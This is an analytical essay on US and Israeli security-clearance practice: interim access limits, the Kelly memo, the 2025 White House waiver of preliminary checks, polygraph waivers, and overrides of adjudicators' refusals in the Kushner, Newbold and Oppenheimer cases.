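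A limit also ends access for many suitable people. In the 8.3 per cent group, ending all interim access would remove eleven suitable people for every unsuitable one. An official can do better by reviewing the open files. Suppose a quick review finds significant derogatory information on 6 of the 8 unsuitable people and 8 of the 88 suitable ones. If the agency withdraws access from those 14 and extends it for the rest, 8 suitable people lose access instead of 88, and 2 of the 82 people who keep it are unsuitable, or 2.4 per cent.

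### The Kelly memo, measure by measure

Kelly signed a five-page memo to McGahn and the national security adviser, H.R. McMaster, on 16 February 2018, nine days after Porter's resignation. He wrote that the White House "should — and in the future, must — do better." Three of the memo's measures directly addressed how long interim access could last and how unfavorable information was passed on.

**Ending the older Top Secret interims.** Kelly ordered the White House to end, within a week, interim clearances at Top Secret and above for anyone whose investigation or adjudication had been pending since 1 June 2017 or earlier. The November halt had not affected these older cases. A person whose case had been pending since 1 June had waited 267 days by the 23 February deadline, almost exactly the maximum that the memo allowed for future holders.

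The White House carried out this measure, at least in large part. Washington Examiner's *White House Watch* (2018) reported that the downgrades affected Kushner and more than a dozen other staff. Federal Times reported that four Commerce Department appointees also had interim clearances revised or revoked, and that some of the people affected by the changes lost their jobs. However, this was a one-time reduction, and without a limit on later interim clearances, their number could grow again.

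New interim clearances would last 180 days, with one possible 90-day extension if no significant derogatory information had turned up. Previously, they had no end date. Four days before the memo, a reporter asked Sanders whether the White House had any rule on how long staff could work on an interim clearance, and she declined to answer.

If Porter's interim access began on inauguration day, the 180-day limit would have ended it on 19 July 2017, two days before the FBI delivered its completed investigation. The March report should have ruled out an extension. Even with one, his access would have ended on 17 October, 113 days before he resigned. The condition on the extension matters more than the number of days, because it requires someone to review the file. Much the same review cut the unsuitable share from 8.3 to 2.4 per cent in the invented figures.

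Kelly set a goal of being told about significant derogatory information on senior staff within 48 hours of its discovery. The Anchorage Daily News noted that he was unsure this was achievable. The measure addressed delay at the FBI, which White House officials were then blaming for the affair.

Kelly's 48-hour rule addressed the smaller part of the delay. A reporter at Sanders' briefing dated the first wife's FBI interview to 25 January 2017. If that is right, the bureau took 37 days to pass on derogatory information, and the rule would have saved about five weeks. The remaining 341 days passed after the information had reached the White House. Another of Kelly's orders came closer to addressing this longer delay. The FBI was to deliver completed files on senior staff to the counsel by hand and describe the worst findings aloud, which would make it hard for anyone to claim that a report had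 gone unread. But neither order required the counsel to suspend access or take any other action once he had the information.

The remaining measures were mostly administrative. CBS News' *John Kelly orders changes to the White House security clearance process* listed written protocols for reviewing files, a status report on every pending case at least monthly, and a rule barring interim clearance holders from some highly classified information without Kelly's approval. A monthly report in December would have shown Kelly that the FBI had returned Porter's file weeks earlier.

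Nobody outside the government can say whether the White House kept to the 180-day limit or the 48-hour goal. Congress asked for records, and in February 2019 the new White House counsel, Cipollone (2019), argued that the memo would satisfy any duty to report to Congress on the clearance process. Elijah Cummings, who chaired the House Oversight Committee, replied that the reporting law had passed three months after the memo, and that the memo proposed reforms to be "implemented as appropriate" without describing a process in use (Cummings (2019)). By his account, the White House had offered a 90-minute briefing and a look at a few guidance documents, but had handed over nothing.

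A presidential memorandum in January 2025 kept a time limit, granting a list of staff immediate interim TS/SCI clearances for up to six months. This is close to Kelly's 180 days, but a time limit is a weaker safeguard when the people it covers have not gone through preliminary checks.

### Jared Kushner's downgrade

Kushner was the hardest test of the cut-off because he was the president's son-in-law and handled Middle East peace and relations with Mexico. He had held an interim TS/SCI clearance since early 2017. He had repeatedly amended his SF-86 since then to add financial holdings and foreign contacts he had left out, according to The Soufan Center's *Security Clearances in 2018* (2018).

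While holding an interim clearance, Kushner read the president's daily intelligence briefing, attended classified meetings and sent his own requests for information to the intelligence agencies. One official told the Washington Post that interim holders were not supposed to see the daily briefing, but that nobody enforced the rule against him (Parker and Dawsey, 2018, *Security clearances downgraded for Kushner, other officials*).

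In February 2018 a senior Justice Department official warned the White House that significant new information would further delay Kushner's clearance. Kelly received a briefing about Kushner around the time he signed the memo. On 23 February McGahn, who had been unable to get the briefing himself, wrote to Kelly that this information raised "serious additional concerns" and that he could support nothing above interim Secret until he knew more. He accepted that the investigation might yet clear Kushner, and that the president could grant the clearance regardless (Axios' *Leaked McGahn memo reveals alarms about Kushner's security clearance* (2020)).

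The downgrade to Secret took effect that day. President Trump had said publicly that he would leave the decision to Kelly, and Kelly had declared full confidence in Kushner's ability to do his job. The general cut-off helped both men because Kelly could take Top Secret access from a member of the president's family without accusing him of anything, under a rule that applied to everyone whose case had been pending as long. If Kelly had singled out Kushner, he would have had to give reasons, and the reasons were classified. The rule covered only interim access, though, and by May 2018 Kushner had a final Top Secret clearance, over the objections of career adjudicators (Dobush (2019), in *Trump Official Overruled Curb on Jared Kushner's Security Clearance*).

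### Were slow investigations to blame?

Defenders of the White House argued that the holders were victims of a slow system. Kushner's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, said that a dozen or more people at his client's level were also waiting, that delays were not uncommon in a new administration, and that no one had raised concerns about Kushner's application (South Carolina Public Radio's *Chief Of Staff Kelly Wants New White House Security Clearance Rules*). Dan Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, told the Associated Press that "we have a broken system" (Las Vegas Review-Journal).

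The general figures support them. The Soufan Center noted that in late 2017 a Top Secret clearance took 501 days on average, against a target of 114. Federal Times cited a GAO finding that the share of agencies meeting their timeliness targets for TS/SCI cases had fallen from 59 per cent in 2012 to 10 per cent in 2016. An aide who had waited a year under those conditions might well have had nothing wrong in his file. This is the situation in the second row of the table, where most sound cases are still open and the time a case has been open is weak evidence about the holder.

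But senior White House staff normally receive priority, according to the Soufan Center, which also observed that an interim clearance of more than a year was unusual even for a complicated case. For a rough comparison, CNN's records show that Gary Cohn, Kellyanne Conway, Hope Hicks and Stephen Miller all had full clearances by November 2017. Cohn had his even though he had been president of Goldman Sachs and officials had said that wealth and foreign financial ties slow an investigation. If many colleagues of similar rank have completed vetting, a case that is still open is closer to the third row of the table than to the second. Lowell claimed that nobody had raised concerns, but within days McGahn wrote of "additional" ones.

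The FBI delivered a completed investigation of Porter about six months after he started work at the White House. He resigned 201 days later. The bureau's follow-up work took 76 of those days. The other 125 passed at the White House, 27 of them before the security office asked for more interviews and 98 after it had the answers. Slow vetting therefore prolonged his access, mostly at the adjudication stage. Understaffing may partly explain the delay. Newbold told the committee in 2019 that she had never seen the office so short of people and experience, and that some of its staff had no training in adjudication.

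The defence is strongest as a point about fairness. An aide should not lose his reputation because the government is slow, and a downgrade harms even someone who did nothing wrong. Parker and Dawsey described a typical Secret document as an embassy cable on a country's internal politics, while TS/SCI can cover drone targeting or covert operations. An adviser limited to Secret material can still do much of his diplomatic work, but he will miss intelligence that bears on it.

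An aide who is not to blame for a delay in his vetting should not necessarily keep the higher access until the delay ends. A limit on interim access is not a penalty, and it can be right to apply one to a blameless person when the people still waiting have become a riskier group. If a backlog is causing the delay, the better remedy is to move the oldest cases to the front and check whether each is waiting for an investigator or for an answer to a particular question. An aide who is waiting for an investigator has a fair claim to an extension, but one whose file contains an unanswered question about foreign money should drop to Secret until someone answers it.

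## Waiving the preliminary checks

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump gave TS/SCI access to a list of White House staff without requiring them to complete a vetting form or an official to read one. Both steps have already happened when an aide's access is reduced to Secret until someone explains the foreign money in his file.

### The memorandum, clause by clause

The Federal Register's *Memorandum To Resolve the Backlog of Security Clearances for Executive Office of the President Personnel* (2025) has four short operative clauses.

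Under the first clause, the White House Counsel, the president's chief lawyer, gives the White House Security Office a list of people who are "hereby immediately granted" interim TS/SCI clearances for up to six months. The president has already made the decision, so the counsel only fills in the names, and the security office acts on the list without judging anyone. Under Executive Order 12968, by contrast, security staff judge each person, and the agency must justify and limit the access.

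The second clause adds immediate access to the buildings and technology that each person's job requires. The third lets the counsel add names "as necessary," with no maximum number and no closing date. The text does not make clear when the six months begin for people added later. If they begin on the date of the order, every clearance on the list lapsed on 20 July 2025, but if they begin when each person is added, the counsel could still have been starting new ones that summer. The wording also does not prevent him from listing the same person twice.

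The fourth clause allows the counsel to revoke anyone's interim clearance, again "as necessary." The executive order is stricter, because an unfavourable result ends temporary access at once. Under the memorandum, an aide whose investigation went badly would keep his access until the counsel withdrew it or the six months ran out. To withdraw it, the counsel would first have to admit that he had put the wrong person on the list.

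The memorandum does not mention the SF-86, a records check or a date by which an investigation must begin. Perez, Cohen and Lillis report in *Trump grants temporary security clearances to officials who have not been fully vetted* that some of the incoming staff had never handled classified information and would normally have needed at least a review of their form first. Others had gone through some vetting but had never taken the polygraph that the intelligence agencies require for access to their classified network.

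The order combined an interim clearance with a waiver of the checks that interim clearances depend on. It was probably lawful, because the president has authority over access. Lindy Kyzer, a clearance specialist writing in Defense One's *Trump wants a faster security clearance process, too*, took the six-month limit as a sign that the White House still intended these people to go through a full investigation. She thought the order had less to do with a backlog than with the president's wish to clear the people he wanted when he wanted.

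### The argument over the backlog

The president's stated reason was that new staff could not enter the White House complex or use its computers without clearances, and he blamed the Biden administration for the backlog holding them up. The FBI did have hundreds of applications waiting. Perez and colleagues reported that it moved dozens of agents onto the work from around the country, and that some officials pressed them to finish in as little as 24 hours.

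Critics replied that Trump's transition team had helped create the queue. Candidates usually settle terms with the FBI before the election, but Trump began letting the bureau screen his nominees only in December, according to Nextgov's *Senior Democrat wants to know who in the Trump White House got Top Secret clearance* (2025). That left the FBI six to seven weeks, including Christmas, to investigate the new administration's senior staff.

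The critics seem to be right about the cause, but this does not settle what the White House should have done on 20 January, because an aide without a badge cannot do his job, whoever is to blame. The backlog is still a weak reason for the memorandum, because it was a backlog of full investigations, and an ordinary interim clearance already lets people start without waiting for one. The memorandum saved only the time needed for the preliminary checks. Early decisions for high-risk posts have recently taken about 24 days across the government, and White House staff normally get priority, so the saving was perhaps three weeks. NOTUS's *Trump's Rush List for Security Clearances Poses Risks* cites experts who said the law already provided a quick route to temporary clearances.

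The order was also broader than the complaint behind it. Many White House jobs require a building pass and a computer but don't require access to intelligence reports. The president could have issued passes and computers immediately and limited TS/SCI access to people whose forms had been reviewed.

If late paperwork justifies skipping the checks, a team that dislikes the checks also has an incentive to file late. Nobody has shown that the transition team planned this, though it had resisted the formal process and preferred to vet candidates itself.

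*'Highly unusual': White House halts FBI background checks for senior staff* (Faulders and Martinez, 2025) reports that in February 2025 the White House ordered the FBI to stop background checks on dozens of senior staff and moved the work to the Pentagon. Agents had interviewed a handful of aides by then, and White House officials thought the process too intrusive. The checks may not have suffered much from the move, since the Pentagon's investigators handle most federal cases. Kash Patel, the new FBI director, expressed full confidence in them. But a shortage of time is a hard explanation to accept, because the order stopped investigations that were already under way.

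The White House did not publish the list, so outsiders could not judge how much risk it carried. Sources told Faulders and Martinez that the list included dozens of high-level staff. Gerald Connolly, then the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, asked in a letter for the names and investigation records of everyone listed (House Oversight Democrats, *Ranking Member Connolly Emphasizes the National Security Risk of the White House Foregoing Background Checks*, 2025). Members of the Senate Intelligence Committee told NOTUS that they had not seen the list either. One former official predicted that foreign intelligence services would share less with a White House full of unvetted staff. That harm is plausible, but no foreign service appears to have publicly confirmed it.

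### When the six months ended

The White House does not appear to have extended or repeated the order. It also does not seem to have disclosed how many people on the list completed their vetting, how many failed, or what happened to anyone still waiting in July 2025. The best available evidence comes from two aides, although no report places either on the list.

Sergio Gor ran the Presidential Personnel Office, which vets appointees across the executive branch. Five months into the administration, he had not submitted the form for a permanent clearance, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump's Vetting Official Hasn't Been Fully Vetted for His Own Security Clearance*. The Dispatch's *How Sergio Gor Cashed in With Trumpworld* put it at six months. Both articles relied on the New York Post, so they are not independent reports.

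Natalie Harp, the president's executive assistant, controls much of what reaches him. She worked in the West Wing for more than a year without starting the clearance process, according to an MS NOW report summarised in Mediaite's *Trump Reportedly Had to Intervene After Natalie Harp Kept Declining to Seek Security Clearance*. A senior White House official confirmed that she had received several extensions for the paperwork (Prior, 2026, *Trump Aide Natalie Harp Went Over A Year Without West Wing Security Clearance*). The Secret Service and the counsel's office grew concerned, and Trump eventually intervened. Harp then filed the forms, was investigated and had her clearance by August 2026. The delay caused no known harm, but it created a security risk because nobody had grounds during that first year for knowing that she would be cleared.

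A time limit on access does not start an investigation, which can begin only once the applicant submits the form. Most high-risk cases have recently taken up to about 148 days. At that pace, someone listed on 20 January would have had to submit the form by about 22 February to get a result before the six months ended. The memorandum would have been much stronger if access had lapsed after two weeks for anyone who had not submitted it.

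### The State Department's waivers of 1961 and 1962

The Kennedy administration, also in a hurry, used an emergency procedure to place appointees in the State Department before anyone had fully investigated them. By early 1962 the department had granted 152 waivers to high-ranking officials, according to a senator's speech in the Congressional Record. The senator was defending Otto Otepka, a security officer who opposed the practice, so he had good reason to make the practice look bad. But press reports at the time gave a similar figure. The Senate Internal Security Subcommittee's *State Department Security* (1962) includes testimony that senators took on the subject over five days between March and June 1962.

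Otepka, who ran the division that evaluated security files, told the subcommittee in November 1961 and March 1962 that some new appointees were getting rushed clearances. In a letter to a newspaper, headed *The Otepka Case*, he recalled telling his superior, John Reilly, of his concerns about one group of cases and recommending that the department not waive the investigations.

Reilly and Otepka then gave the Senate conflicting testimony. In May 1963 Otepka met the subcommittee's chief counsel, J. G. Sourwine, after working hours to discuss the conflicts, and prepared a long memorandum for him with exhibits from department files. He admitted that the memorandum was classified Confidential but argued, in *U.S. Security Aide Defends Conduct*, that it contained no investigative data and so did not violate the spirit of the security rules.

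The department filed charges against Otepka on 23 September 1963 and ordered his dismissal for "conduct unbecoming a State Department officer" (quoted in the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee's *The Otepka Case—IX*). While he appealed, he still earned $20,585 a year for what he called demeaning tasks (*Rostow Denies Security Clearance Refused Him*). In 1967 the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, chose to reprimand and demote him instead of dismissing him.

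The waivers certainly exposed secrets to people whom nobody had investigated, but it is much less clear that they did any damage. One hostile article, *Heat's On State Department In Otepka Case* (1963), alleged a backstage effort to bring back former security risks, including Alger Hiss, a diplomat convicted of perjury in 1950 after a former Soviet courier accused him of spying. Hiss never returned to the department. The provable harm was to Otepka, and through him to the vetting, since his colleagues could see what had happened to an officer who objected. He bore some blame because he passed a classified document to someone outside the department, but he had already tried his superior, who had made the decisions he was objecting to.

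### The FBI's polygraph waivers

The FBI has required a polygraph of all applicants since 1994. ProPublica's *FBI Director Kash Patel waived polygraph tests for deputy, senior staff* (2025) reported that Patel had exempted three newly hired officials from passing it: Dan Bongino, the deputy director; Marshall Yates, who handled relations with Congress; and Nicole Rucker, Patel's personal assistant. People familiar with their clearances said that all three then obtained access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI). Bongino's job included approving surveillance missions and reading the president's daily intelligence briefing. One former official knew of only one waiver in seven years under the previous director, for an outside expert whose polygraph result was inconclusive.

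Officials told ProPublica that Yates and Rucker had not cleared the polygraph, but its reporters could not establish whether Bongino had taken it. An FBI spokesman denied that any of the three had failed. However, the test has no formal pass or fail. An examiner may find deception or reach no conclusion, and either result is normally enough to block a clearance, so the denial does not rule out such a result. The spokesman also said that political appointees did not have to take the test, but four specialists in the field disagreed. Bongino said that he had held a clearance for more than ten years while protecting presidents and had met every background check requirement for his post (Washington Examiner's *Bongino slams 'nonsensical' report that Patel waived his FBI polygraph exam*).

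The timing of Patel's waivers matters. If he exempted Bongino before any test, he chose to go without that evidence, but if he exempted Yates and Rucker after an examiner had found a problem, he set aside evidence he already had. The second case would be close to an override, although the examiner judges only one test, while an adjudicator judges the whole case.

A director who doubts that polygraphs work has a reason to drop them for all applicants, but no particular reason to exempt his own assistant. There is a respectable argument for waiving the test, since experts disagree about whether it works and an adjudicator may learn more from an applicant's ten years of cleared service. But the bureau went on using it. Former employees told ProPublica that the bureau had recently used polygraphs to ask senior staff whether they had criticised Patel.

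The bureau handled Rucker's lack of a clearance better. From 20 January 2025, when she started, a senior security official escorted her to the director's suite until she was cleared. An escort reduces the risk only modestly, but it lets someone work while limiting what they can see unsupervised.

An employee of the FBI's Security Division filed a formal complaint that the waivers broke bureau policy, and the Justice Department's inspector general also received a complaint. Neither appears to have led to a published finding. When Senator Dick Durbin asked Patel at a September 2025 hearing whether he had signed any waivers, Patel said he would have to get back to him. In August 2026, The New Republic's *Why Did Natalie Harp Wait Over a Year to Get a Security Clearance?* called Bongino the former deputy director. Nobody seems to have publicly tied any of the three to a loss of classified information.

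### Eli Feldstein and the Israeli prime minister's office

Patel made a decision, but nobody is known to have decided that Eli Feldstein could work beside the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, without a clearance.

Feldstein had been a spokesman for the Israeli army and then for Itamar Ben-Gvir, the far-right national security minister. He joined Netanyahu's media team soon after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023. Reports cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Netanyahu aide Eliezer Feldstein suspect in leaking document to harm hostage deal* said that he failed vetting by the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, and therefore served as an adviser. He may never have been formally employed, according to ABC News' *Israel investigates leaks that appear to have bolstered Netanyahu as Gaza truce talks stalled*. He still accompanied Netanyahu on visits to sensitive security sites (Ynetnews'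 *The leak, the publication, the arrest*).

Netanyahu's spokesman, Omer Dostri, later said that Feldstein had worked in the office for a few months, left after failing the clearance, and then continued briefing reporters of his own accord. Israel National News reported that Feldstein strongly rejects this account. In either case, the refusal seems to have changed Feldstein's title more than his access. The office failed to enforce the refusal if Dostri is right, or kept using a man it knew had failed the clearance if he is wrong.

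Prosecutors say a military intelligence reservist gave a classified document about Hamas to Feldstein, who leaked it to the German newspaper Bild. The resulting article portrayed Hamas as manipulating the hostages' families and in no hurry to end the war, which suited Netanyahu's position. According to the indictment, as described in JURIST's *Israel prosecutors indict prime minister's aid for leaking information to German newspaper* (2024), the leak was meant to influence public opinion about the hostages. Police arrested Feldstein on 27 October 2024, and prosecutors indicted him on 21 November. The most serious charge against him, passing classified information with intent to harm the state, carries a possible life sentence, while the reservist faces up to seven years (The Media Line).

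Israel's Supreme Court moved Feldstein to house arrest (JNS's *Netanyahu aide in leaked docs case released to house arrest*), and by April 2025 he was on trial (AFP's *Netanyahu aide on trial in new case troubling Israeli PM*, 2025). While still facing the charges, he said on television that Netanyahu had known about the leak and supported it. Netanyahu's office denies this, according to Ynetnews' *Former Netanyahu aide reveals call*.

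This case comes closest of all to proven harm, but its link to vetting is weaker than it looks. Bild published its article, but the damage to intelligence is less certain. Military investigators said the document's release could compromise Israel's collection methods, not that it had (JNS's *Main suspect in leaked docs case claims Netanyahu knew all*). Feldstein's lack of a clearance also did not give him the document. The prosecution says he got it from a soldier whose charges include theft by an authorised person, which suggests that the soldier had official access. Feldstein's position near the prime minister probably mattered more, because it made him a useful person to give the document to. Refusing him a clearance while keeping him close did not prevent the leak, though excluding him from the office altogether might have.

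### Choosing what to drop

An official considering waiving a check must decide which one, for how long, on whose authority, and whether anyone will carry out the check later. The four cases differ on all these points. In the last column, "exposure" means only that people who had not passed a check could see secrets.

| Case | Check dropped | For how long | Who decided | Done later? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
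| White House list, 2025 | All preliminary checks | Up to six months | President, with names from his counsel | Not known | Exposure |
| State Department, 1961–62 | Full investigation before starting work | No public limit | Department leaders | Not known | Exposure; proven harm to Otepka's career |
| FBI, 2025 | Passing a polygraph | No reported limit | FBI director | No later test reported | Exposure; alleged breach of policy |
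| Feldstein, 2023–24 | The clearance itself | No limit | Nobody on record | He had reportedly already failed | Alleged harm, with criminal charges |

The harm from dropping a check depends on how many unsuitable people only that check would catch. In the invented example of 1,000 applicants, 20 were unsuitable and the preliminary checks stopped 12 of them. Suppose that reading the form stops 8, searching the records also stops 8, and 4 of these people are caught by both. Dropping either check alone then lets in 4 more unsuitable people, but dropping both lets in 12 more. An official who approves waivers one at a time can easily underestimate their combined effect, because each waiver seems to do little harm while the other check remains. The memorandum of January 2025 dropped all the checks at once.

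The time a check takes also matters. Reading a completed form takes hours, while interviews can take months. An official under pressure should therefore waive the form last, since skipping it saves the least time and investigators need it for everything that follows. The engineer's missing interview in the besieged city is a much better candidate for a waiver, because it could not have been done soon.

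A waiver should set a deadline for the missing check. Without one, a postponement easily becomes permanent, as seems to have happened with the polygraph waivers. If the check is impossible, as the engineer's interview was, the official should record that and decide what to keep the engineer away from.

Waivers also need the usual separation between vetting and hiring. Patel reportedly signed for his own assistant, and the White House Counsel could add anyone his colleagues wanted. A bill by two House Democrats, Don Beyer and Ted Lieu, would have given the FBI the final decision on clearances for the president's staff, unless the president overruled it and notified Congress within 30 days. He could still have appointed a needed adviser quickly, but he would have had to put his name to the decision. Congress took no action on the bill, according to Nextgov.

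If a check finds a problem after someone has started work, the agency has to find out what that person has already read. It can do that only if it has recorded their access from the first day. These records matter most for people who started without any checks, because nobody knew at the outset which files to keep from them.

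## Overruling a recommendation to refuse

A department head may override a completed adjudication that recommends refusal for either of two reasons. He may think the adjudicator misjudged the risk, perhaps because the applicant has repaid a foreign loan and the lender has died. He then has to answer each of the adjudicator's concerns with facts. Or he may accept the adjudicator's view of the risk but decide that the government needs the applicant enough to take it. In that case, he has to show that the need is real and then try to reduce the risk. A department head who never chooses between these reasons can avoid both tasks by hinting that the danger is exaggerated when someone asks about conditions on the clearance, and that the applicant is indispensable when someone asks about the loan.

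### What a sound override puts on record

Suppose the man who hid a loan from a foreign businessman is an engineer, and the department wants him to repair a failing satellite. The department head could record a sound override on one page:

| Element | What the department head might write |
|---|---|
| The risk found | He hid a $60,000 loan from a businessman close to a foreign government, still owes $20,000, and denied it when first asked. |
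| Why this person | Two engineers know the control software. The other has retired and would need four months to catch up. |
| Conditions | He sees nothing about the lender's country, repays the loan within 60 days and reports any contact with the lender. |
| Who takes responsibility | I have read the adjudicator's full report and accept the remaining risk. (Name, signature, date.) |
| When to review | In 90 days, or at once if he breaks a condition or new information arrives. |

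The entry on need is the easiest to get wrong, because it should compare the engineer with the next best candidate, not with leaving the post vacant. Suppose, in invented units, that choosing him over that candidate brings the department 10 units of benefit, that a betrayal would do 400 units of harm, and that the chance of betrayal is 4 per cent. The expected harm is 16, so the department head should refuse. If the conditions halve the chance of betrayal, the expected harm falls to 8 and the override is worthwhile. But if the retired colleague would do the work nearly as well, so that the engineer's advantage is only 5, the department head should refuse him even with the conditions.

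Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but a leader who has to write about each one separately will find it harder to pass off an applicant's talent as proof that he is safe. The adjudicator's report should also stay in the file unchanged, so that whoever reviews the case in 90 days can see the original warning.

### Tricia Newbold's list

In the White House personnel security office, a first-line adjudicator normally made a recommendation on each file and Tricia Newbold reviewed it. Both were career staff, and the office's director, Carl Kline, could overrule them. Newbold had worked there for 18 years under presidents of both parties. In 2018 she began listing people whose refusals her superiors had overturned, and she had 25 names by the time congressional staff interviewed her in March 2019. They included two current senior White House officials, along with contractors and other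 staff across the Executive Office of the President. According to the House Oversight Committee's memo on the interview, the adjudicators' concerns included foreign influence, conflicts of interest, personal conduct, finances, drug use and crime.

Newbold accepted that her refusals could be overruled, telling the staff that the president "absolutely has the right to override" them. Cummings, the committee's chairman, also accepted the president's authority, in House Oversight Committee Democrats' *White House Whistleblower Comes Forward in Oversight Committee Investigation of Security Clearances* (2019). Newbold objected that senior officials were overturning refusals "without memorializing the risks they were accepting." She thought that if adjudicators had listed five disqualifying concerns, anyone who overruled them should answer all five in writing, so that another agency opening the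 file could follow the reasoning.

Newbold described the cases of three senior officials in some detail. In the first, she and the first-line adjudicator recommended refusal because of foreign influence, outside activities and personal conduct. Kline approved the clearance with a note that "the activities occurred prior to Federal service." In the second, the first-line adjudicator recommended refusal in a 14-page summary. When Newbold told Kline that she agreed with it, he instructed her not to touch the case and soon approved the clearance himself.

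The third official worked at the National Security Council, and Newbold had prepared a refusal. Kline, who she said had been speaking to the official every day, asked her to change it. She declined, then emailed him that he could override her if he gave his reasons. The refusal stood, and the official later left the White House. Changing the recommendation would have damaged the record more than an override, which leaves both the warning and the superior's decision in the file. If Newbold had rewritten it, the file would have shown an ordinary approval, and later readers would have had no reason to ask about conditions.

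On 30 January 2019 the chief security officer, Crede Bailey, suspended Newbold for 14 days without pay. The stated reason was that she had not followed Kline's policy on scanning documents into separate PDF files. She had no earlier disciplinary record. After the suspension she learned that managers had removed her from second-level review, and Bailey announced a plan to take away her supervisory duties. Newbold, who has a rare form of dwarfism, said that Kline had repeatedly moved the security files out of her reach. She had filed a discrimination complaint against him in October 2018.

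The suspension may have begun as a dispute about office procedure, although it was a harsh penalty for a first offence. Whatever the motive, her removal from reviewing had a larger effect on security, because files now went straight from the first-line adjudicator to Bailey and one fewer experienced person could object before he decided.

### The answers from Kline and the Republicans

Kline testified behind closed doors on 1 May 2019. He said that nobody had ever told him to change a decision or tried to influence one, and that he would make the same decisions again, according to a Republican memo cited in the Washington Examiner's *White House official hits back at press amid security clearance controversy*. He also reportedly confirmed that he had granted clearances against the advice of lower-level staff.

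Kline's reasons in particular cases remained secret because the White House had not authorised him to discuss individual files (Hosenball (2019), in *Official says White House never told him to change a security clearance*). Democrats complained that he would not answer questions about Kushner or anyone else, while Republicans called him forthcoming (Caldwell (2019), in *House Democrats not satisfied with Kline answers on security clearances*). Both descriptions could be accurate, since he seems to have talked freely about whether he was pressured but refused to discuss individuals.

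Two other security officials supported Kline that June. Bailey testified that he had felt no White House pressure over any clearance and had the "utmost confidence" in Kline's judgement, according to The Hill's *Career officials rebut claims of White House interference in security clearance process*. Cory Louie, a former information security chief, recalled only "pressure for speed and efficiency without compromising standard" (Law & Crime's *WH Security Officials*). Louie had spent just two weeks in the office under Trump, so he could have missed a great deal. Bailey knew the office far better, but he had an interest in defending how it was run because he had been Kline's superior and had suspended Newbold.

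The Republican staff who attended Newbold's interview published their own account the same day as the Democrats. According to House Oversight Committee Republicans' *Democrats' White House Security Clearance Transcribed Interview* (2019), she considered only four or five of her 25 refusals to be for "very serious reasons." Only three of the 25 people refused were senior White House staff, and one was a custodian. She did not know how many of them later received a clearance or saw classified information. The staff compared the four or five serious cases with the roughly 5,000 people in the Executive Office of the President and concluded that her concerns seemed overblown.

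The details about the 25 people correct any impression that Kline waved through two dozen presidential advisers. The comparison with 5,000 is much less useful, because most of those people never received an unfavourable recommendation that could be overturned. The share of such recommendations that Kline overruled would be more informative, but the White House never published it. Strickler, Dilanian and colleagues (2019) provide the nearest substitute in *Officials rejected Jared Kushner for top secret security clearance, but were overruled*. Their two anonymous sources counted at least 30 overrulings under Kline and only one in the three years before he arrived. The sources added that this White House attracted many people with complicated finances and histories, so some increase was likely under any director. A director who never overruled his staff would also have been a poor check on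 their mistakes.

Republican staff also objected that Newbold had no direct knowledge of why Kline had overruled her. This was true, but it supports her complaint, because she was the second-level reviewer, and if she could not find his reasons, another agency probably couldn't either. A stronger objection is that she had only "briefly" looked at Kline's entry on the first senior official. Without the files, nobody outside the White House can check whether she missed something.

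### Jared Kushner's final clearance

The first senior official on Newbold's list was Kushner, according to people familiar with the documents and testimony quoted in The County's *Kushner identified as White House official denied security clearance*. White House logs date his final Top Secret clearance to 1 May 2018, in an entry bearing Kline's initials, CLK. Ivanka Trump received hers the same day.

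The exact findings of Kushner's background check are still secret. Strickler and colleagues reported that it raised questions about his family's business, his foreign contacts and travel, and meetings he held during the 2016 campaign. Officials from at least four countries had privately discussed how to manipulate him through his business dealings and financial difficulties. His family's company owed more than $1 billion on a Manhattan office tower, and in 2016 it had sought investors in China and Qatar. A person familiar with his case replied that nobody had proved any allegation of foreign influence or improper investment, and Kushner said all the accusations against him had turned out to be false.

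Kline's note that the activities came before federal service partly answers these concerns. The adjudicative guidelines count giving up a conflicting outside activity in an applicant's favour. But foreign influence depends on the ties and debts that a person still has. Even if a meeting in 2016 is over, a family company can keep seeking money after a relative joins the government. By Newbold's account of the file, Kline had not addressed the difference between past activities and continuing ties.

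A president may well need an adviser whom he trusts completely, and Kushner's defenders could reasonably have argued that no career diplomat could take his place. If so, someone should have recorded that argument and specified what Kushner should stay away from. The only reported limit came from the CIA, which decides on SCI access for senior White House staff. When its officers saw Kushner's file, one of them called the White House to ask how he had received even a Top Secret clearance. By early 2019 the agency had still not approved him for SCI, which kept him from reports by spies and from intercepted communications. This limit reduced the risk a good deal, but Kline's approval had not required it.

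It also remains unclear who made the decision. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that Kushner and Ivanka Trump pressed Trump, who then told Kelly to give Kushner the clearance. Kelly was uneasy enough to record the request in an internal memo. Trump denied giving any such order, and Kushner's lawyer said the case had gone through the normal process. Kline's testimony does not settle the matter, because nobody has established whether Kelly passed the request on, and Kline may have approved Kushner for his own reasons.

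The difference matters because different rules applied to the two men. Trump could grant access on any ground he liked, so if the decision was his, one signed sentence from him would have shown who was responsible. Kline had to explain how the file met the published guidelines, so one sentence was too little if he made the decision. Trump denied any part in it, and the White House did not allow Kline, who signed it, to explain it.

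### General Groves orders a clearance

The best example in favor of overrides is probably J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, where the United States built the first atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, chose him as director even though hardly anyone he consulted was enthusiastic. Oppenheimer had almost no administrative experience and no Nobel Prize. Groves was sure that another physicist, Ernest Lawrence, could do the job, but Lawrence was running a separate process for the project that Groves believed would collapse without him.

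Groves recalled in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* in 1954 that the security officers reported they "could not and would not clear him." They objected to Oppenheimer's associations. He had been close to Jean Tatlock, a member of the Communist Party, and his wife had once belonged to it. In 1943 he reportedly said that he was not a Communist but had probably belonged to every Communist front organisation on the west coast. Groves read the original evidence, including interview reports, rather than rely on the officers' conclusions, because he thought that security staff could not always tell what was significant in a project like this one.

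On 20 July 1943 Groves signed an order to clear Oppenheimer without delay, "irrespective of the information which you have," calling him "absolutely essential to the project." In a memoir excerpted in Isegoria's *He had had almost no administrative experience of any kind* (2025), Groves later explained that he thought Oppenheimer's value outweighed the risk and wanted to end the discussion.

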